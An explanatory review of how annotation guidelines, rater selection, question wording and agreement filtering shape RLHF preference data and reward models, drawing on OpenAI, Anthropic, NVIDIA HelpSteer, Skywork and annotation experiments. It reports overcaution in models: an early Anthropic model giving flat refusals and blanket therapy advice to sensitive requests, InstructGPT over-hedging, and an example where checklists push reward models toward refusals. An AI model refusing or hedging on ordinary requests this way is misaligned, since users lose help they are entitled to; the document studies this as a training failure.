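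When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty, but they didn't test this by collecting labels without the instruction.

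Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the model was aligned partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions about hard cases. Doing the work as a paid job also influenced the labelers' choices. They called for more research on how instructions affect the data and the model.

### Anthropic lets crowdworkers decide

In April 2022 Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which described a project that left much more to its raters' judgment. Crowdworkers held conversations with an AI model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

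Bai and colleagues gave several reasons for not defining "helpful" and "harmless" closely. They wanted to test training techniques rather than prescribe what the words mean. They thought human feedback was most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as much value for the money as a smaller, intensively checked dataset.

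The usual checks also worked poorly for conversations. Bai and colleagues tried having crowdworkers review each other's choices, but those who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart. A minimum agreement score would have penalized the people who supplied the hardest conversations. The models also changed often, which changed the replies crowdworkers compared.

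Anthropic instead selected crowdworkers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, conjecturing that people who wrote well would also judge well. It is doubtful that this worked, because the researchers' impressions of crowdworkers' conversations agreed poorly with the same people's performance as reviewers. At the time of selection, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

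Anthropic's instructions were lighter than OpenAI's, but crowdworkers could still open a page of worked examples, which said the AI should be helpful in the way a friend or an expert would be. If a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, a reply that invents a price of $317 is "a terrible response", while a good reply admits that the model has no current information and gives a rough idea. The page also warns against invented websites, idle chatter and overconfidence, and says the AI should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Researchers wrote to a select group of crowdworkers daily on Slack and discussed difficult cases with them, so unwritten rules could spread there as easily as in OpenAI's chat room. The main difference in method is that Anthropic didn't remove people for disagreeing with its researchers.

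Crowdworkers didn't always follow their instructions. They often preferred replies with broken web links, although they were supposed to view links with great suspicion. Similarly, the resulting preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) sometimes strongly preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance, even though Anthropic had asked raters to reward humility. OpenAI had asked for humility too, and its model hedged too much. Instructions to raters therefore don't determine what a model learns. However, the preference model's worst failures involved answers written by people, and it had been trained only on machine-written ones.

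Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on about 63% of choices, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's projects. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, and the researchers suspected these were unusually hard because the preference model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. The largest preference model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained only on crowdworkers' choices. Training on many people's choices probably averaged out some individual errors, as pooling three labels did at OpenAI. So the 63% figure understates how closely the data as a whole matched the researchers' judgement.

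### Asking for the more harmful reply

Even with loose definitions, the wording of the question affected the data. Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more harmful reply to explore how badly the model might behave. For training, the other reply counted as the better one. After the first turn, the conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the data contained many examples of bad behaviour to avoid but very few thoughtful responses to harmful requests.

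A flat refusal is never the more harmful of two replies, so it always counted as the better one. An early version of the model learned to give the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and recommended that others ask raters for the better reply instead. In early trials, though, some crowdworkers got confused when they had to provoke harmful replies and choose the least harmful one at the same time.

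*Constitutional AI*, a follow-up from Anthropic, explains the evasiveness more briefly, saying that crowdworkers had rewarded it. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies. If crowdworkers liked evasive answers, a developer who wants a model to follow users' preferences might have to accept them. If the question left no better answer to choose, the labels are weak evidence of what crowdworkers would have liked. Bai and colleagues' description of the procedure supports the second reading, at least for later turns of a conversation.

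### Why the agreement rates don't form an experiment

The projects differ in too many other ways to conclude that training labelers raised agreement with researchers from 63% to 77%. Correcting for chance alone changes the gap between the results. The last column of this table assumes that all the options were equally likely to win.

| Project | Task | Researcher–rater agreement | Corrected for chance |
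|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four cheerful continuations | 44% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four Reddit summaries | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two Reddit summaries, whole training set | 73% | 0.46 |
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two replies in a conversation | 63% | 0.26 |

The 44% from 2019 is about as far above chance as Anthropic's 63%, because its chance level was lower. InstructGPT's 72.6% doesn't belong in the table because it measures agreement between labelers.

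Raters can check a summary against its source text, but they often have no such reference for a reply to a personal question. Agreement also depends on which outputs raters compare. Within the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers and the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient labelers and the easiest pairs. That 20-point range is wider than the gap between OpenAI's 77% and Anthropic's 63%.

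The fairest available comparison is between OpenAI's two summarization projects, which used the same source of Reddit posts and shared several researchers. By the second project, the gap between labelers and researchers had closed. But OpenAI had changed the instructions, the feedback, the choice of labelers and the timing of data collection together, so nobody can tell which change closed the gap.

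### Splitting the question, and keeping the guideline private

Later developers could also raise agreement by asking narrower questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, and agreed on 69.00% of the helpfulness choices and 66.53% of the safety choices. When the researchers asked for a single overall preference but kept the rest of the labeling procedure the same, agreement was 61.65%. Crowdworkers and researchers also agreed more often when the questions were separate.

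When raters answer separate questions about safety and helpfulness, they don't have to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. The developer decides that later, when it sets the balance between the two scores in training. Any disagreement among raters about that balance is therefore missing from the higher agreement figures. A developer with a safety policy may want this, but one that wants to know how users would weigh the two qualities has removed the question whose answers would have shown it.

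Commercial guidelines have since become much harder to examine. Lambert notes that people outside the lab don't normally see them. By contrast, OpenAI published all of its 2019 instructions for judging a summary, which ran to a few lines. A reader who notices that InstructGPT hedges can find the instruction about humility and ask whether it caused the hedging. If the guideline is confidential, the reader can see a model's habit but can't tell whether users like it, raters happened to like it, or the developer told raters to choose it.

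## Two experiments that changed only the instructions

Two experiments, neither on preference data, had people judge the same items under different instructions. They therefore come closer to isolating the effect of guidelines than any of the preference projects at OpenAI and Anthropic. In one, people decided whether social media posts were hateful. In the other, they checked clothes, meals, dogs and online comments against invented rules.

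### The same 200 posts under three prompts

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of the hate speech experiment, and *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (Röttger, 2023) gives the results. The researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts came from an older dataset in which three annotators had labelled each post. The researchers chose only posts on which those annotators had split two to one, with a majority for "hateful" on half of them.

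The first group had to say whether they personally felt the post was hateful, and to ignore what other people might think. The second group had to say whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, and to set their own feelings aside. They also got a link to detailed guidelines. The third group, a control, answered the question about criteria with only a short definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, such as women, or targets people for belonging to one.

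| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Röttger and colleagues predicted that both groups given criteria would agree more than the group reporting their feelings. The short definition did not raise agreement, probably because people still had to decide for themselves what counts as abusive. The detailed guidelines raised it by about 20 percentage points. However, the control prompt also left out the request to set feelings aside, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the guidelines' detail.

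Röttger found no systematic difference between the two low-agreement groups in which posts caused disagreement. Random answers would have scattered the disagreement differently in each group, so the raters weren't just guessing. This fits the stable split that Baden and colleagues describe, and it suggests that people with only a short definition fell back on their own views.

The size of the effect depends on the posts. All 200 had already divided annotators. Röttger and colleagues note that a dataset of clear cases can get very high agreement with minimal guidelines, so a project with mostly easy items would gain much less from detailed ones.

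### Did the guidelines change the verdicts?

Agreement rose because fewer raters dissented, which shows that some individual labels changed. But as in the necklace example, agreement alone can't show whether the majority's verdict changed.

Röttger's results don't include the share of posts that each group called hateful, but the two agreement measures together give an estimate of it. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives (Ao − kappa) / (1 − kappa), where Ao is the observed agreement. For the group that reported their feelings, this is (0.739 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.674. With two labels, Fleiss' chance agreement is also p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of the rarer label, so p was about 21% in that group. The same calculation gives 17% with the detailed guidelines and 20% with the short definition. These estimates assume that the published agreement percentages are averages over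 pairs of annotators, as is usual.

If the rarer label was the same in all three groups, the guidelines changed the overall share of hateful labels by only three or four points. They could still have changed which posts received that label. For example, a rule about protected groups might remove the label from a vicious insult to one politician and add it to a casual slur that few people had personally minded, leaving the total unchanged. Röttger released the individual labels, so anyone can compare the groups post by post, which is the right way to test whether the guidelines changed the content of the data.

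### A survey or a policy

Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate a choice they think every dataset creator should make between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own beliefs, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief that the creator has written into the guidelines. Neither approach is better in general, because each supports a different use. Coyne's distinction between raters who represent the public and raters who extend the developer's judgement leads to much the same choice.

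Descriptive annotation is useful because it shows who disagrees and about what. In one study that Röttger and colleagues cite, people in eight countries disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but those in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. A developer can use such data to estimate how many users would accept a model's decision, or to model each group's views separately.

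But a good survey is expensive. The developer has to choose a population and may need dozens or hundreds of people per item to represent it. One toxicity study had 641 annotators, but they rated only 15 examples. Taking a majority vote afterwards hides the disagreement that the survey was supposed to record. Like Coyne, Röttger and colleagues doubt agreement statistics in this kind of work, because differences in belief lower kappa just as mistakes do.

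In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two AI answers they would rather receive, and the instructions did not say that a more personalized answer was better. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they favored the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested reward models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better", because the milder preferences were too inconsistent. So even when a developer asks people for their own preferences, some of the disagreement comes from people changing their answers.

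The case for prescriptive annotation starts with organizations that have to act consistently. A social media company moderates posts under a written policy and needs a model that applies that policy regardless of what individual annotators think. When annotators disagree, the company knows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and it can fix either problem. Written guidelines also let other people see and challenge the belief they encode, though not when preference guidelines are kept confidential.

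*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) is a current example. Its 36 annotators labelled tweets according to Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. The researchers planted test items in each batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch for relabelling if an annotator missed the planted hate speech. Like gold labels, this check is suitable when annotators are applying a policy, but not when they are being surveyed for their opinions.

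In prescriptive work, someone must decide whose belief goes into the guidelines, and marginalized people may have no say in that decision. No guidelines cover every case, so annotators will still use personal judgement for the rest. They also need training and enough time to look things up.

Röttger and colleagues most strongly recommend choosing one approach and stating which it is. Otherwise, the data neither represent a range of beliefs in an interpretable way nor apply one belief consistently. They reviewed eleven abuse datasets and couldn't clearly place two of them in either category. One of those two supplied the 200 posts for the experiment. Its annotators had a short definition of hate speech but also had to judge subjective matters such as the writer's intent. Anthropic's 2022 project, with its loose definitions and page of worked examples, is similarly hard to place.

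A declaration doesn't guarantee that raters follow it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using the same 12 guidelines to classify 200 news sentences as subjective or objective. One pair of annotators chose the labels in the usual way, and reported relying more and more on their own criteria and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. The other pair recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence without ever seeing the labels, which the researchers worked out afterwards.

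The second pair's alpha for the resulting labels was 0.46 in the first batch and 0.58 in the second. For the guidelines it was only 0.29 and 0.39, because the two annotators often reached the same label through different guidelines. Annotators can therefore agree on a label without applying the same rule. Collecting the extra information took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences instead of 60. With only two people per method, the study is weak evidence about which method gives better agreement, but the gap between labels and guidelines was measured within the same pair.

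### Ticking features and judging violations

The form of a question can change the answer even when everyone has the same rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes of conduct, each listing three features. An item breaks a code if it has any one of that code's features.

| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations when computed from features |
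|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | A lot of bare skin; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

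For each code, Balagopalan and colleagues collected 2,000 photographs or comments. In one condition, 20 people per item, who weren't told about the code, said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a response as a violation if the person had ticked at least one feature. In the other condition, 20 different people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

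The computed method produced more violations in all four settings, although both methods should give the same result if people simply saw features and applied the rule. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately, the share with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% of comments to 37.8% of meals.

Most items were fairly clear, but labels from the two methods differed more on disputed items. Balagopalan and colleagues called an item contentious if at least 20% of the people identifying features disagreed about it. Among contentious meals, 63% received significantly different labels under the two methods. People are also most likely to challenge decisions about contentious items.

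A third condition tested whether people who read the code had understood the features better. "High skin exposure", for example, means something different at a nightclub than at an office. This condition asked about features but added context, such as that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school, or the meals "healthy and wholesome". On average, the labels still differed significantly from direct judgements of violations in all four settings. For meals and dogs, context made no significant difference to the feature labels. For comments, it raised the share of items that differed from direct judgements from about 4% to 10%.

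Part of the gap could come from errors adding up across the three features. Suppose a dog has none of them, but someone has a 10% chance of wrongly ticking each one. The chance of at least one tick, which the formula counts as a violation, is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. A person who judges the dog as a whole makes one decision instead of three and may well be wrong less often.

This can't be the whole explanation, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they were judging violations. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave items the benefit of the doubt when the question was about breaking a rule. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the building's rules might harm its owner, while wrongly calling it large is only a bad description. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but it did rule out two others, at least on a subset of the items. Asking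 whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

Balagopalan and colleagues assigned people to conditions less strictly than Röttger's experiment did. They released jobs for one condition after another and blocked people from joining a second condition for the same code. The groups could therefore have differed in other ways, although the effect remained after adjustments for age and gender. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, and a random sample of meals or comments might show a smaller gap. Finally, the codes were fictional, so the crowdworkers knew that their answers would not be enforced against anyone. Real enforcement might make people even more cautious, or a professional inspector might get used to enforcing the rule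 strictly.

### Harsher models, and who is right

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items that people had judged directly for violations. Models trained on computed violations were less accurate and more often misclassified acceptable items as violations. The loss of accuracy was equivalent to the loss from adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data or removing 50% to 95% of the data.

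For the comments, the researchers also tested a larger model, which was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one when both learned from computed violations. Training the smaller model on direct judgements instead improved its accuracy by about 5.5 points. Results on comments varied a lot between training runs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a developer could easily spend more on the larger model than on checking the question raters are asked.

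The models' errors in these results are departures from direct judgements, so they count as errors only if the developer wanted the verdicts that people give when they judge violations. A school that wants to enforce its meal policy strictly could reply that the direct judges were too lenient, and that ticking features removed their leniency. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that the direct verdict is the right standard because an automated system is supposed to reproduce the judgements people make about violations. But they also call it an open question whether people should establish the facts first or reach a verdict and then justify it.

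### Two meanings of "descriptive"

The two groups of researchers use the word "descriptive" differently. Röttger and colleagues use it when raters give their own opinion rather than apply somebody else's rule. Balagopalan and colleagues use it when raters say what is there rather than judge whether something breaks a rule, which they call "normative". The same question can therefore be descriptive in one sense but not the other.

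| Question to the rater | Röttger and colleagues | Balagopalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Descriptive | Descriptive |
| Does this post meet these criteria for hate speech? | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
| Does this comment contain obscene language? | Depends on whether the guidelines define "obscene" | Descriptive |
| Does this comment break the forum's rules? | Prescriptive, if the guidelines explain the rules | Normative |

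Balagopalan and colleagues point out that both of Röttger's main conditions are descriptive in their sense, because both ask for facts, though subjective ones. Even annotators with detailed guidelines only had to decide whether a post was hate speech, not whether its author had violated a policy. The boundary isn't sharp, since saying that a post meets the criteria for hate speech is close to an accusation. But if Balagopalan and colleagues are right, a platform could write excellent guidelines, reach 94% agreement, and still end up with more posts labeled as violations than if it asked the same annotators whether each post breaks its rules.

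### When a guideline turns "better" into a checklist

Preference guidelines often break "better" into separate qualities, such as accuracy, safety and length. OpenAI let its labelers weigh these for themselves, but some developers ask about each quality separately and compute the winner with a formula. Asking separate questions raised agreement in *Safe RLHF*, but an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues suggests that the computed winner may not be the answer the same raters would choose.

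Results about yes-or-no labels don't carry over directly to comparisons. If a checklist makes raters slightly harsher about both answers, the effect can cancel out, but it doesn't when only one answer has the doubtful feature.

Suppose a user asks how to fast for a day. Answer A gives practical steps, and answer B refuses and recommends seeing a doctor. All raters find A more helpful, but the guideline says that a safe answer always beats an unsafe one. When raters are asked whether each answer "contains risky health advice", 60% say yes for A and none do for B, so B wins the majority vote. When they are asked whether A breaks the safety rule, only 40% say yes, and A wins. These percentages are invented, but the 20-point difference is about as large as the biggest gaps Balagopalan and colleagues found. A reward model trained on responses to the first question would learn to prefer refusals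 in doubtful cases, even though most raters didn't think A broke the rule.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested checklists on AI answers. They prompted an AI model to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate response to each of 30 legal tasks. From task to task, the 51 lawyers alternated between scoring the three responses against a detailed list of criteria and choosing the better response in each pair.

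The pairwise choices matched the intended order much better than the checklist scores did. The response from the higher level won 66.9% of the direct comparisons, but only 54.2% of those based on checklist scores, where 50% would be chance. Direct choices also took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a checklist. The checklists did poorly partly because they were often too coarse to detect the differences between responses. About three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion were ties.

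But the intended order came from a prompt that asked for more depth and completeness at the higher levels, so it isn't an independent measure of quality. Higher-level responses also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge another 300 pairs in which the weaker response was the longer one, and estimated that about 66% of the direct choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that held for the whole study, the direct choices would keep only about 6 of their 17 points above chance. That is close to the checklists' 4 points, which were not corrected for length. The correction could be too large, because some of the extra length may reflect real legal quality. The direct choices also compared pairs while the checklists scored single responses, so the study doesn't show what a checklist does when raters see both answers together.

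There is also evidence in favour of checklists. For *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared pairs of speech recordings on five qualities and on overall preference. An equal-weight sum of the five judgements predicted the majority's overall preference about as well as a more flexible formula, which was right 92.1% of the time. In that setting, a winner computed from the checklist would usually match the one people had chosen. However, the researchers left out pairs without a clear overall majority, where a checklist is most likely to give a different result. They also warn that the five qualities may not be exhaustive.

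A developer can test whether its checklist changes which response wins by collecting judgements on specific criteria and judgements of overall quality. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) collects both kinds from AI judges, who score a particular criterion under one prompt and overall quality under another that doesn't mention that criterion. With human raters, the developer could randomly assign half to use the checklist and half to make an overall choice on the same pairs. If the winners differ mainly on a few qualities, the parts of the guideline that cover those qualities are the ones to review.

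### Random assignment in preference comparisons

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns different guidelines to people comparing AI answers and then trains reward models on the results. The closest experiment is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Participants compared short drives by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for a coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Because participants learned these values beforehand, the researchers knew the correct reward and could check whether a model recovered it from the choices.

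People can sensibly choose between two drives by adding up the points each has earned so far or by judging which vehicle is making better decisions. The first method might favour a vehicle that collects a coin while heading away from the destination, and the second favours one that heads straight there. An algorithm built for one method will misinterpret choices made with the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to change how people choose without changing what they value.

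In one experiment, two groups each learned to calculate a different one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it with feedback. A control group got no training. Each group had ten people, who judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training moved choices significantly towards the rule participants had learned.

Another experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The question about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards adding up points. The question about decisions had no significant effect, perhaps because people without special instructions already tended to choose on that basis. In a version with random teleports, a question meant to encourage one way of choosing significantly encouraged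 a different one, so developers can't assume that rewording a question will have the effect they intend.

The effects on the learned rewards were mixed. Both changes to the question led to reward models that produced near-optimal driving more often than the control group's data did, if the algorithm assumed the matching way of choosing. So did training people to judge decisions. But training people to add up points led to a worse reward model than using untrained people, even though the trained people's choices followed the rule much more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to different rewards explaining the same choices equally well, which left too little information in the choices about what the raters valued.

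The groups were small, and a drive on a grid is much simpler than an AI answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most preference data for language models concern a single reply, where the different ways of choosing between drives are largely the same. Their check also depended on teaching everyone the true reward. A developer comparing guidelines for AI answers has no true reward to check against, and would have to test each reward model on the choices of people who had seen none of the guidelines.

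## Datasets that filter for agreement: HelpSteer and Skywork-Reward

Developers can also raise agreement after rating ends by choosing which votes to keep. They may drop pairs of answers that divided the raters, pairs where the preference was weak, or votes from raters who often differed from the rest. The published dataset then has a high agreement figure, even though the raters' judgments haven't changed.

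When a developer keeps only the votes that agree best, an agreement figure calculated afterwards partly measures that selection. Suppose five raters choose between two answers by tossing coins, and the developer keeps the three votes that agree best. At least three of the five votes always match, so the three kept votes agree 100% of the time. Selection usually adds less agreement in real projects, because raters read the answers and use finer scales.

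Filtering for agreement, like the majority votes in the first section, helps if raters disagreed because of careless mistakes, as in the arithmetic example. In the necklace example, it removes either the minority's votes or the whole question.

### Three rounds of HelpSteer

NVIDIA publishes the HelpSteer datasets openly for training reward models. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 US raters score answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people scored each answer, and two more scored it if the first three helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two.

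NVIDIA kept the three closest sets of scores. Its vendor, Scale AI, removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others, and the two companies clarified how the guideline applied to difficult cases, such as unclear prompts. NVIDIA then dropped the pairs where scores for either answer were still more than two points apart, removing about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, it excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between raters came from individual preferences rather than misunderstanding, and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise.

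In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) describe a companion dataset for which raters compared the two answers directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They again kept the three closest votes, and they dropped the pair if those votes were spread over more than 2 points. For example, if the votes were −3, −1, 2 and 3, they kept −1, 2 and 3, which have a spread of 4, so they dropped the pair. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. They also dropped pairs whose average vote rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, which removed 22% of the remaining pairs. Together the two rules removed about 30% of the pairs and left 7,118.

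The agreement figures are weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Stage | HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | HelpSteer2-Preference, direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After the main clean-up | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| After the last exclusion | 0.791 | 0.878 |

In HelpSteer2, the first increase reflects both clearer instructions and deleted scores, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. In the companion dataset, the whole increase from 0.489 to 0.878 came from deletion. Dropping near-ties also raises kappa indirectly, because the remaining votes lie further apart. Chance would then produce larger disagreements, and kappa measures the observed disagreements relative to those.

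The guideline for direct comparisons puts following the user's instructions first, then correctness, then formatting. Raters should also penalize unnecessary length and prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers, a rule close to the invented one in the necklace example. They should vote "slightly better" when the difference is minor or "a matter of personal preference". If two raters slightly prefer one answer and the third slightly prefers the other, the average rounds to zero and the pair is excluded. If all three apply the length rule, the pair stays. The filter therefore tends to keep pairs where the guideline has already settled a question of taste.

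*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters, including programmers, science graduates and speakers of 13 languages other than English. It used the same rules about the closest votes and the spread, and reached a weighted kappa of 0.890. It dropped pairs with a wide spread on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. Reviewing a dropped pair again could resolve the disagreement if raters had missed something, but not if their tastes differed.

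### Agreement within groups, different standards between them

The code section of HelpSteer3 had the highest agreement of the four sections, at 0.897. Programmers rated responses under a guideline that covered comments and coding style as well as correctness. But a reward model trained only on this section chose the correct program in just 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a test where guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to reward style, while the test measures only correctness.

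Results from another test, RM-Bench, support this explanation. When the right answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, the code model chose it 94.0% of the time, more often than any other model trained on part of the data. When the wrong answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, accuracy fell to 52.2%. A company that wants readable code might still find the dataset useful, particularly if combined with data about correctness.

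The multilingual and English sections both had agreement above 0.85, but combining them produced a worse reward model than using either alone.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General, science and code sections (English) | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual section | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All sections | 78.5% | 68.9% |

When researchers made the wrong answer longer, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

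The two vendors' raters also used the scale differently. Scale AI's raters, who judged the English sections, most often called one answer "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also supplied the votes for HelpSteer2-Preference, which were mostly near the middle, and the code prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. Measuring agreement within each section couldn't reveal differences between sections.

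### Skywork's guideline for every pair

Skywork-Reward-V2, which the Chinese company Skywork AI released in July 2025, applies selection on a much larger scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. AI systems had generated most of the text. The procedure works as follows:

1. AI models describe each pair by its type of task, how objective the preference is, how controversial it is, what a good answer should have, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.
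2. Human annotators check these descriptions and use them to choose the better answer. They may consult search engines and AI models but make the final decision themselves. They start with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discard those they can't decide.
3. A reward model trained on AI labels takes a test on the human labels. Where it does badly, the researchers find similar pairs and have several AI models label them, with up to eight human-labelled pairs as examples. They repeat this for eight rounds.
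4. For the remaining millions, AI judges and two reward models, one of them trained only on human labels, decide which existing labels to keep.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Those labels then influenced the selection of 26 million. If the annotators shared a habit, such as preferring bullet points, the procedure could reproduce it throughout the dataset.

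Liu and colleagues measured how well different methods reproduced the project's human labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

For objective pairs, a plausible explanation is that tools help annotators catch errors, so the human labels that the AI models match are often right. Subjective pairs usually have no fact to look up, so the rise from 77% to 84% after adding examples may mean that the models had learned the annotators' conventions. With the examples, they matched the project's labels more often than people working without AI tools did.

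A small experiment also tested how much the guidance helped. Annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of support, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 with labels made from only the conversation and the answers, 72.1 when annotators also had the descriptions and guidelines, and 74.2 when they had the full protocol with tools. This is close to the experiment on guidelines and reward models that the previous section described as missing. But the same people worked under every condition, on different pairs, and the three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points even before the experiment. The benefit of the full protocol is therefore fairly clear, but the smaller gains are less certain.

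Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even with a careful protocol, some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal", and that following a prepared guideline may miss minority preferences. They also explain that they avoid conflicting labels because, in early trials, reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues, such as text format. They didn't publish those trials in detail because they considered them under-studied.

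One version of the model also learned from the 14 million discarded pairs, with the winner and loser swapped. In a sample check, people agreed with 92% of the swaps. If the original label recorded a rater's real minority preference, the swapped label would record the opposite. This is less of a concern here because the researchers had put all the pairs originally labelled by people into the earlier, more closely supervised stage.

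### What the benchmark gains prove

Researchers usually test a reward model by giving it pairs of answers with a known winner and counting how often it scores the winner higher. The main part of RewardBench has 2,985 such pairs. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and three older datasets. They also reported accuracy on an optional part of RewardBench, which consists of test sets from earlier preference projects.

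| Training data | RewardBench, main part | Earlier preference test sets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant, a volunteer project | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| The first HelpSteer, with one rater per answer | 66.1% | 67.7% |

HelpSteer2 did much better than the first HelpSteer on the main part of the benchmark but slightly worse on the earlier test sets. The large lead can't be credited to filtering alone, because HelpSteer2 also had newer answers, more raters per answer and clearer instructions.

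Wang and colleagues left the earlier test sets out of their main result for three reasons. They thought these sets favoured models trained on matching data, which may explain the score of Anthropic's dataset but not those of Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer. Some other developers hadn't reported results on these sets. Models often scored below 70% on them even after training on the matching data, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign of labelling errors.

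But an accuracy below 70% doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because disagreement between raters could also cause it. If two people choose the same answer 63% of the time, as crowdworkers and researchers did in Anthropic's comparison, even a perfect predictor can match individual choices at most about 75% of the time. The limit is lower if some pairs are unanimous and others evenly split.

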